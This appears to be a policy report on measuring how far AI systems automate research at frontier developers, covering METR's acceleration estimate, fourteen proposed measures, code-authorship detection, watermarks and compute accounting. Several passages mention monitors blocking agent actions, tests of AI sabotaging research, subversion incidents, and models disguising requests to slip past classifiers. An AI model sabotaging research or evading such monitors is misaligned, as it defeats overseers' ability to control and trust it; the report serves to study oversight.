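METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has since produced a higher estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the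 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's estimate depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models put it at 1.4. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its own higher figure to data from models Anthropic had not yet released.

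METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. This is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not produced a sustained doubling than the headline suggests, because METR compared the company's pace with its own past, while Anthropic compared it with a world without AI help. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without that extra help, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation over METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.1 times, so Anthropic was probably right in August, though the top of that range is slightly more than a doubling.

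Automation grew much faster than progress. The share of work that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months, and no estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress rose nearly as much. A regulator can therefore learn little about how fast AI is advancing from the share of code that AI writes. That share is more relevant to a rule about who does the work, but only if it covers the research in question.

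### Incentives to report high or low figures

At present, companies can gain from reporting high automation. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude would be able to find ways to train models with less computing power "entirely by itself", according to Willison's transcript of the video. It presented such discoveries as an advantage that would be hard for rivals to copy. OpenAI had set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced in a report on 6 September that it had succeeded.

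Neither case shows that a company inflated its figures, and both companies published caveats that made their numbers less impressive. But investors and recruits have little reason to object if a company defines "leads" generously.

Under a ban, the same companies would gain from reporting low automation, and they could lower most of these figures without reducing how much of the research AI does. A manager could split an agent's eight-hour task into eight short ones and have someone click "approve" after each. The company could tell its rating model to treat borderline AL4 work as AL3, or reclassify some research as product engineering. Requiring at least one human intervention per task would make OpenAI's figure for long tasks look better, even if the interventions were trivial.

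Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which gives the company a reason to be careful about the speed-up it reports. This may already have affected its public Risk Report, which described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. After METR's November report, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

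The public learned of Anthropic's doubts only because METR, an outside organization, had read both the public and private versions. Anthropic had let METR read the private version, and the public wording was defensible.

Figures published before a ban would make it harder for developers to under-report later. If Anthropic reported an AI share of 26% in August 2026 and 3% in the first quarter of a ban, a regulator could ask which work its agents had stopped doing and whether their running time had fallen too.

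### Recomputing the figures from raw logs

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its index and have third parties validate it. Even with full access to a company's records, an outsider could confirm some figures much more fully than others.

| Figure | Records needed | Could an outsider recompute it? |
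|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent spending per researcher | Token logs, dated prices, staff list | Yes |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday | Start and end times of agent sessions, staff hours | Yes, with a rule for waiting time |
| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter | Logs of computing jobs | Yes, with a definition of one experiment |
| OpenAI: successful 4 to 8 hour tasks with human help | Agent transcripts | The interventions, yes; success and difficulty need a new judgement |
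| Anthropic: share of work that Claude leads | Slack messages, documents, instructions to the rating model, weights | Only by rating the work again |
| Anthropic and Google: share of code written by AI | Code history, plus a log of who wrote each line | Only if the authorship log exists |
| Anthropic: growth in benchmark scores | Scores of released and unreleased models | Yes |
| METR: share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | Interviews, usage data, benchmark scores | No, because it is a judgement |

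An outsider could check Anthropic's index by drawing a random sample of a few hundred pieces of work and having two people rate each one without seeing Claude's rating. If the two often disagreed, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would be too vague to use in a rule. If they agreed with each other but not with Claude, the automated ratings would more likely be wrong.

Staff polls are harder to check, because an auditor could recount the answers but would still not know whether they were right. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing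 and coarse questions.

The public cannot repeat even METR's calculations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

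An auditor with full access would have a lot of data to examine. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. But these figures cover only that platform, and OpenAI's cover most, but not all, of its agent use. An auditor could reproduce a published figure exactly from such logs and still miss agents running elsewhere.

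## Fourteen measures of research automation and which a regulator could require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each chose which figures to publish, so their reports have different gaps. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed 14 measures that any developer could track. The measures are meant to track how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. A regulator deciding what to ask of developers could start from this list, although Chan and colleagues did not design it to catch rule-breakers.

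### The fourteen measures

The measures fall into four groups: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, operational measures that track research as it happens, and organisational measures that describe how a company divides its people, money and permissions. The last two columns give the authors' own ratings of how feasible each measure is and how sensitive the results would be.

| Group | Measure | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
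|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research skills | How well AI systems do tasks such as replicating a paper | High | Low |
| Experiments | Comparison trials | How AI systems, people and mixed teams perform on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Oversight tests | How often a company's checks catch an AI system under orders to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
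| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How prone AI systems are to deception, sabotage and cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | How much less computing power the same test score takes each year | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
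| Operations | Researcher time | How researchers divide their hours between activities | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects | How many AI-generated outputs have faults, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and how much their performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
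| Organisation | Compute use | How computing power divides between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What agents may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The experiments mostly measure what AI systems can do. A developer that fully obeyed a ban could still own models with very high scores, so an inspector needs measures of what happens inside the company. Five measures are particularly useful: high-stakes decisions, researcher time, permission lists, compute use and capital share.

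### Decisions, time and permissions

Khanna's proposed ban depends on whether people made the decisions, and staff would report on this directly in the survey of high-stakes decisions. The survey would cover choices such as starting a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. For each one, staff would record whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they oversaw it. A company could add these questions to its existing approval forms once it had defined which decisions count as high-stakes.

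The answers would be subjective. Suppose an agent ranks five possible training runs and a manager approves the top one. A manager with no prior view might report adopting the agent's recommendation, while one who already favoured that run might report only receiving analysis. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could have reputational reasons to understate AI's role, and a ban would add legal ones. They rate the answers as highly sensitive because they reveal strategy and internal decision-making. The survey would also miss small experiments, which can produce important advances on only a few chips.

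The time allocation measure would use tracking software on researchers' computers. An AI system would sort on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI tools and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. A large shift from coding and design to instructing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation.

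Review time is more informative alongside a count of what agents produce. If agents write 400 experiment plans in a week and the team spends ten hours reviewing them, each plan gets 90 seconds on average. But an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading, and the software can't record a researcher thinking about a problem on the way home. Hours can also shift because the company changed its priorities. The paper rates sensitivity as low to moderate, depending on how detailed the categories are, and predicts that employees will have privacy concerns.

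A permission list records which actions agents may take and how much human approval each requires. It might cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data, along with any important exceptions. Companies that use agents already have to make these decisions, so the main work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list up to date.

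If a law required human approval for every training run and a company's list of agent permissions let agents start runs without it, the list would be written evidence of a policy that conflicts with the law. A list that complies with the law is much weaker evidence that the company does, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. An inspector should therefore compare the list with the computing cluster's access settings and a sample of actual jobs. Sensitivity is moderate to high, since a detailed list could expose security weaknesses. A summary stating only whether agents can change production code on their own would expose less.

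### Computing power and spending

Compute use is the amount of computation, in FLOP, that goes to each activity: evaluation, experiments, internal inference, service to customers and each stage of training. Internal inference includes running coding and research agents. If it triples along with customer use, the company may simply have grown, but automation is a more likely explanation if customer use stays flat.

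Developers already track computing power closely to control costs, but they may not label it by activity. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label jobs on the cluster and another to label agent and chat logs. Anthropic can already make some of these distinctions. According to Mint, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the AI-driven part of that compute.

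Companies could still draw the categories differently. When a model writes practice problems for its successor, one developer might count the computation as internal inference and another as training. More efficient software can also let agents do the same work with less computation, so their share of the total could fall while their role stays the same. The authors rate this measure as highly sensitive because rivals could learn from it how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many developers stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training in 2024, though the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Checking that the underlying job records are accurate is a separate technical problem.

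Capital share is easier to collect because finance departments already have the numbers:

capital share = compute spending on R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes staff, compute and other costs. Ignoring the other costs, a company that spends $5 billion on compute and $1.5 billion on staff has a capital share of 77%. If it spends $12 billion and $2 billion the next year, the share rises to 86%. Automation could explain the increase, but so could several other changes:

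| What happened | Compute | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 77% |
| The company buys chips to run research agents | $12 billion | $2 billion | 86% |
| It buys the same chips for a training run that people design | $12 billion | $2 billion | 86% |
| Chip costs rise by 80% and the work stays the same | $9 billion | $1.5 billion | 86% |
| Agents replace staff, using the existing chips | $5 billion | $0.83 billion | 86% |

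Figures on compute use could separate spending on agents from spending on training, so the authors suggest reading the two measures together. Even then, capital share is too coarse to reveal a single project. Adding a prohibited project with $50 million of compute to the $12 billion would raise the share by about 0.05 percentage points. If the project ran on chips the company already owned, the share might not change. Disclosing capital share is moderately sensitive for a company, since it reveals the basic structure of its spending but not its research methods.

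### Reports to governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly using industry-wide totals. They name high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share as promising candidates for this reporting. They advise companies to track permission lists and researcher time themselves, and suggest that outside organisations estimate compute use and headcount from public sources.

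Industry totals protect trade secrets but are of little use for enforcement. Suppose five developers each use 10 units of computing power for internal inference, and one of them then triples its use. The total rises from 50 to 70, but the regulator cannot tell which company is responsible. To investigate a breach, it would need each company to report its figures confidentially.

A regulator would also need precise definitions, especially for subversion incidents, because a company could report thousands of them or only a handful depending on the definition. Mint reports that in August Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 in total. A separate system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

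For the limits now under discussion, a regulator could usefully add permission lists to the four candidates, because these lists name specific actions that an inspector can check. Capital share would be easy to require but would rarely help with a particular case.

### Epoch AI's task list

Company reports would be easier to compare if every developer divided research into the same tasks. Epoch AI modelled its task list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's closest match to an AI researcher has only 15 tasks, and one of them, about developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

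Epoch AI's list has six categories, which follow the research cycle. The category for running systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, operating hardware and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI tried to split a task when AI seemed likely to take over different parts of it at very different times. It also went into more detail on matters of judgement, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

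Suppose Company A reports that AI does 80% of its experimental work and Company B reports 50%. Company A counted lines of code, while Company B counted working hours, so the figures aren't comparable. With a common list of tasks, both companies would separately rate "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". Both might rate coding at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means that AI leads, but A might rate choosing experiments at level 2 and B at level 4. Company B would then be closer to breaching Khanna's ban, even though it reported the lower percentage.

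Anthropic and OpenAI have both borrowed from this proposal, but for different purposes, so their results still can't be compared. To make them comparable, a regulator would have to require both companies to rate the same tasks, with the same evidence for each level and the same weights.

The list also has to change as research changes. AI systems might share findings without writing the memos that human colleagues need, and Epoch AI acknowledges that these systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of human tasks would miss such work, so companies would also need to report work that fits none of the categories on the list.

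*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes standard indicators of AI's contribution to research, along with reporting standards that protect private information. It suggests measuring the share of research engineering tasks that agents can complete, using tasks like those in RE-Bench, a METR benchmark that compares agents with human experts. This indicator would measure the agents' ability, so a developer could score well without using them for prohibited research. The paper also suggests tracking the share of code changes or experiment implementations that agents complete, which would better reflect actual use.

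### Measuring a trend and proving a breach

To follow a trend, a regulator needs a measure that changes as automation changes, even if the measure is imprecise. To prove a breach, it needs evidence that a particular developer did something the rule forbids.

Suppose a law barred AI from leading more than 25% of a developer's research. An auditor rates a random sample of 400 tasks and finds that AI led 26%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 30%. To show that 26% was over the limit, the auditor would need to rate about 7,400 tasks, and every rating would have to be right. But a sample of 400 would be more than enough to show a rise from 1% to 26%.

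Thresholds for the speed of progress are even harder to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has one based on compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. METR estimates Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times a baseline, with a confidence interval that includes two. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the estimate would drop to about 1.6. OpenAI's threshold for a "High" level of self-improvement is a model as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant." No single statistic would show whether a model had reached it.

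A breach can also have little effect on the measures. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over most research tasks while a single human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that activity might greatly accelerate progress, but on a list of sixty equally weighted tasks it would raise the automated share by less than two percentage points. It could still violate a rule requiring human direction.

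Most of the 14 measures are also lagging indicators that record automation after it has happened. A 60-day waiting period could begin and end within one quarter, so a quarterly average might not show whether a developer used its new model too early.

Companies could manipulate these measures under a ban, just as they could manipulate the figures they publish now. In the capital-share example, paying an extra $1 billion in salaries would lower the share from 86% to 80% without taking any work away from agents. A developer could also relabel agent work as evaluation, or tell staff to keep review windows open longer. Comparing several measures makes manipulation harder. If a company reports a smaller role for AI in decisions while its internal inference triples, an inspector has good reason to ask why, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a new security project that uses many agents.

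Because the figures would come mainly from the companies, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect the data under standard protocols. A company can understate how much AI is speeding up its research without reporting a false number. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

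Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its measures from inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Evaluators would then need to determine whether the research had changed or only the way the company counted it.

Trend measures are better suited to rules with milder consequences. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated research activities that pose severe risks. Crossing one would trigger incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new AI applications. A regulator could also use a threshold to decide which company to inspect first. If the figure turned out to be wrong, the company would lose some time to an inspection but would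 not be penalized for something it hadn't done.

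## Tracing code and papers to the AI systems that wrote them

Several of the measures above depend on knowing what an AI system wrote. If a developer kept no record of this, an inspector could still try to work it out from the code and papers. The inspector could use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to look for statistical traces of AI in finished work. A watermark is a pattern deliberately hidden in a model's output. A provenance record is a log, made at the time of writing, that shows which person or AI system produced a piece of code or text.

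### The GitHub study

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. A function is a short block of code that does one job.

To train the classifier, the researchers needed functions they could be sure were written by a human or by an AI. They took human examples from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Because programming styles change, a classifier trained only on 2018 code might learn to tell old code from new, so they added later functions from two collections of programming problems, for a total of about 4,000 human-written functions. To make AI-written counterparts, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Using two models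 produced a function that did the same job as the original without following its wording too closely. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a model already trained on code. GraphCodeBERT converts a function into a list of numbers based on its words and symbols, its comments and how data moves between its variables. An added layer turns those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of their examples and checked it on the other 20%.

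In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026) reports that the classifier has an ROC AUC of 0.96. Given one AI-written and one human-written function picked at random, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The share of its verdicts that are correct is a separate figure, which depends on the probability threshold the user sets for calling a function AI-written and on how much of the code is AI-written.

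The researchers then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from 31 million commits, which are saved sets of changes to a codebase, made between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from 100,097 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries. To get from flags to a share, the preprint corrects for the classifier's known errors:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

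Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 30% of all functions, AI wrote about (30 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 29%, of them.

The estimated share of American code written with AI rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. Moving from no AI use to the American average was associated with only 3.6% more commits, and experienced developers accounted for all of the increase.

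Some evidence supports the overall trend. The American share jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would be an odd coincidence if the classifier were detecting only a gradual change in human style. Daniotti notes that 29% is close to the shares Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own code, although companies count in different ways. The exact figures are less certain. The share for newcomers fell from 41% in the preprint to 37% in the published version.

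The study covers open-source Python, so it is a poor guide to a frontier developer's private codebase. Python accounts for about 17% of code on GitHub, and many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee. The data end in December 2024, well before Anthropic and Google reported their much higher shares.

### Style and predictability in code

A classifier like this one relies mostly on style. A model may comment every step, choose longer variable names than a hurried engineer would, or check for unlikely errors. Another common approach measures predictability. The detector runs a text through a language model and records the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. Text written by a language model tends to be more predictable than text written by a person.

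Code offers fewer clues to its origin than English prose does. A researcher summarising an experiment in English can order the points in many ways and has several words for most of them. A Python function that opens a file and returns its lines leaves very few choices, and ten programmers and ten models might produce almost the same three lines. Human code is therefore predictable too. Many companies also automatically reformat all their code to one standard layout, which removes some of the remaining differences.

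Accuracy also drops when the code differs from the training examples. Daniotti tested the classifier on code from language models released after the study's data ended and from real conversations between people and models. It still worked, but somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved the results. Retraining would be harder for an inspector, because the models of most interest are unreleased and the developer would have to supply samples of their output.

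The training and test examples were all in Python, so the tests provide little evidence about detection in other programming languages. A frontier developer also writes a lot of code in C++ and in specialised languages for AI chips, and would need a detector trained and tested on each.

Mixed authorship also makes detection harder. The researchers' training examples were either wholly human or wholly AI, and on GitHub they kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. In ordinary work, an engineer may keep half of what a model wrote and revise the rest, and a second model may then clean up the result. Editing generally lowers a detector's accuracy because each change removes some of the original traces. It also makes the correct label less clear, since "human" and "AI" are both partly right.

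To estimate how much AI a developer used, Daniotti and colleagues averaged the results for eight functions at a time rather than relying on the result for a single function. Random errors partly cancel in an average, and the researchers found that averaging fewer functions gave noisier estimates.

### What a flag on one file means

An inspector usually wants to know about a particular file. Suppose a pause bars AI systems from writing code for one research project, and 1% of the project's 10,000 files break the rule. A detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful files.

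| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, against the rule | 100 | 90 |
| Human-written | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, are violations, so most accusations based on a flag alone would be wrong. On a test set in which half the files were AI-written, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The GitHub classifier was tested on matched human and AI versions, so its test results don't by themselves show how often its flags would be correct where AI-written files are less common.

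Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the number of false flags to about 50 and raise the share of flagged files that are violations to 64%. A second detector could also help if its mistakes had different causes, but two detectors that both rely on style may flag the same tidy, heavily commented human code.

The correction formula doesn't solve the inspector's problem here. In this example the detector flags 5.85% of all files, which the formula corrects to 1%. If the true false positive rate on this company's code were 4%, the same 5.85% would imply that AI wrote about 2% of the files. If it were 6%, the formula would give a negative share. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate hardly matters when AI writes 29% of the code, but when AI writes 1%, it shifts the estimate by more than the true share.

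### Word counts in research papers

Frontier developers also produce papers and internal reports, and prose gives a detector more evidence than code does. One approach estimates the amount of AI-written text across many papers rather than classifying each one. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "underscores" became noticeably more common in scientific abstracts, and researchers can estimate how much AI-written text would account for the increase.

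Suppose a certain word appeared in 1% of abstracts before language models, and appears in 10% of abstracts that a model has written or rewritten. It now appears in 2.8% of all abstracts. If *a* is the share of abstracts with AI-written text, then

0.10*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*) = 0.028

and *a* is 20%. With thousands of abstracts and many such words, an estimate of this kind can be fairly precise.

Checking for the word still reveals little about whether any one abstract is AI-written. In the example, humans wrote 29% of the abstracts that contain the word, and 90% of the AI-written abstracts do not contain it. An abstract without the word still has a 19% chance of being AI-written, almost the same as before the check. The method works because these errors balance out over a large collection, which cannot happen with a single abstract.

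The estimate can also become less accurate over time, because new models favour different words and people pick up words from what they read, including text written by AI. An inspector applying the method inside a company would want a baseline from the same researchers' older reports, and samples of text from the models those researchers use now. Even then, the result would combine reports that an agent wrote from scratch with reports by people who asked a model to correct their English, and neither use of AI shows who did the research.

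A population estimate would suit a rule that limits the share of AI-generated text. Scher suggests that an international agreement might limit the amount of AI-generated data used in training, and that inspectors could check this by running AI-text detection on the training data. If the limit were 20% and the estimate came out at 60%, inspectors wouldn't need to know which documents AI had written. But they would first have to establish that the developer had trained on the data it handed over, and Scher considers the methods for proving this not yet ready.

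### Watermarks

A watermark lets a detector identify a model's text without relying on its style. Language models write one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token at each step to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the favoured tokens in the text.

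A person who knows nothing about the key will pick favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. If the software favours a fraction γ of the vocabulary at each step, and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* favoured ones, the test is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens minus the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured at each token and a 200-token paragraph contains 130 favoured tokens. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is 4.2. About one in 90,000 such paragraphs without the watermark would score that high.

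This is a large advantage over a classifier, because the inspector can calculate the false positive rate from the design instead of measuring it on examples that may not resemble the company's code. At one false alarm in 90,000, the 10,000 files in the earlier example would probably produce none. The calculation assumes that each token provides separate evidence, so the inspector must avoid counting the same copied passage many times.

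Predictable code weakens the test because the software can only influence the choice of a token when more than one is plausible. After the opening words of a standard loop, the next token may be almost certain, and favouring another would either have no effect or break the program. Suppose the syntax and earlier lines determine 160 of a function's 200 tokens. About 80 of those will be favoured by chance. If the watermark works as well as before on the other 40, 26 of them will be favoured. The total is then 106, which gives a *z* of only 0.85, and about one in five unmarked functions would score at least that high. The inspector would need about 5,000 tokens of similar code to reach 4.2 again.

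The inspector could count only the 40 open choices, which raises *z* to 1.9. That is still far from conclusive, and the inspector would have to run a language model over the code to work out which choices were open. Combining many functions from the same project would help more. Editing also weakens a watermark, because each replacement token matches it only by chance.

Watermarks could also help enforce a waiting period like Amodei's. If a developer gave each new model its own key, inspectors could tell which model wrote a piece of code, which they probably can't do from style alone when two models are similar. But the developer runs the software that adds the watermark and could turn it off for internal work, where it has no customers to reassure. Inspectors therefore couldn't conclude anything from a missing watermark unless they could also check the model servers.

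### Labels and signed ledgers

Provenance records avoid most of these statistical problems, because someone notes the author when the code is written. The simplest kind is a label on a commit. In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, a commit can include a line such as "Co-Authored-By" followed by the name of an AI tool.

The software engineer Andrew Nesbitt looked for commits labeled as involving AI in 5,682 GitHub repositories, which are behind the software packages that the most other projects depend on (Antipov, 2026, *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*). The share of commits with an explicit sign of AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% by July 2026. Most of the growth came from labels indicating AI assistance, while the share of commits authored by autonomous agents barely changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,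 accounted for 57% of the tools named.

These percentages are far below the 29% that the classifier found for American developers at the end of 2024. Nesbitt counted commits of any size in heavily used packages, while the classifier counted Python functions in all kinds of projects. Still, undisclosed use probably explains much of the gap, since Nesbitt's method finds only what developers choose to declare. Part of the rise over the year may therefore come from better labelling rather than more AI use.

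Only 687 of 3,533 active repositories had any AI label, and ten projects supplied 41% of all labelled commits. A project that requires contributors to disclose AI use could therefore look much more automated than one that doesn't.

The measured share of AI-labeled commits also depends on which labels are counted. RedMonk, a firm that studies the software industry, found AI labels on under 1% of about 24,000 commits in 15 infrastructure projects. According to Antipov, Nesbitt later repeated the count on the same projects and got 0.54% with RedMonk's two kinds of label and 1.05% after adding two more.

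A common format for labelling AI-generated code would remove that ambiguity, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has proposed one. A useful label for an inspector would identify the lines it covers, the exact version of the model that wrote them and the session in which it did so. With only a single label on a whole commit, an inspector can't tell whether the model corrected one comma or wrote a thousand new lines.

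Labels are easy to lose or change. Scher mentions a stronger option, a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code for later audit. In a typical ledger, each entry contains a hash of the new code, a hash of the previous entry, and a digital signature that identifies the account responsible. Altering an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the inspector keeps a copy of the latest hash each week, the developer also can't rebuild the whole chain undetected.

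An inspector can use the ledger to confirm that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true. If an agent's code is entered under an engineer's name, the ledger keeps the wrong name. It helps to have the agent's software write the entry instead of relying on staff to remember, and to compare the ledger with the logs of the servers that run the models. If the server log shows an agent producing a training script at 14:05, and the ledger credits the same script to an engineer at 14:06, the inspector can ask why the two records differ.

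### Who chose the experiment

Even if these methods could identify the author of every line, they would do little to show whether a developer had complied with a rule like Khanna's. Where AI already writes most of a developer's code, a perfect detector would flag most of the codebase, including much code that agents wrote after engineers told them exactly what to build.

An agent's script can look the same whether a researcher or the agent decided to run the experiment, and its watermark and commit label would be the same too. Authorship evidence can also mislead when a researcher types in a change that an agent recommended, such as a new number in a settings file. The edit then has a human author, although the agent made the decision.

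Most of the evidence about who directed the research is in records made before the code existed. Scher proposes that high-risk developers register their research plans with inspectors before starting, with software screening the plans so that approval doesn't take months. For a rule about human control, developers could also state on the form who proposed the experiment and which alternatives they considered. Scher also proposes running classifiers over the full record of what staff asked the models and what the models answered, to find banned research. The same record would show where an idea first appeared.

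These records are most useful when the inspector can put them in order. Suppose an inspector selects a training run from a Thursday. The commit label attributes the script to an agent. A plan registered on Wednesday names a researcher as the experiment's proposer, so the run looks like lawful human-directed work. But the request log shows that on Tuesday she asked an agent "What should we try next?", and it replied with the plan she filed, word for word. Meeting notes from Monday might change the assessment again if they show that her team chose that line of research and asked for ways to test it. Without a shared reference number linking the notes, request, plan, code and run, reconstructing this sequence could take days for one experiment, and a developer may run thousands.

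Each record has weaknesses. Scher warns that users or models may disguise their requests so that a classifier passes them as harmless, and that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Interviews may also become less reliable as automation spreads. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who hand work to agents without supervising it could lose their detailed understanding of the codebase. Such a researcher might be unable to explain why her team ran one experiment and not another.

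Authorship may not matter for rules about the content of research, such as the restrictions in the MIRI agreement. These rules ban a training method whether a human or an AI wrote it, and automated code review would check what the code does.

A duty to register plans would also make some breaches easier to prove. If every experiment above a certain size needs a registered plan, then running one without a plan breaks the rule, whether a person or an agent thought of it. The inspector would only have to show that the experiment ran and that nobody had registered a plan for it. This would require a complete list of the jobs run on the developer's chips.

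## Accounting for the computing power that developers use internally

Inspectors can use compute accounting to test whether a developer's list of jobs is complete. They add up the computing power that the listed jobs used and compare it with what the developer's chips could have supplied over the same period. If the totals are far apart, the developer has to explain the difference.

### Where the computing power goes

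Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the total research cost $2 billion, but it would be $3 billion if the cost were spread over three.

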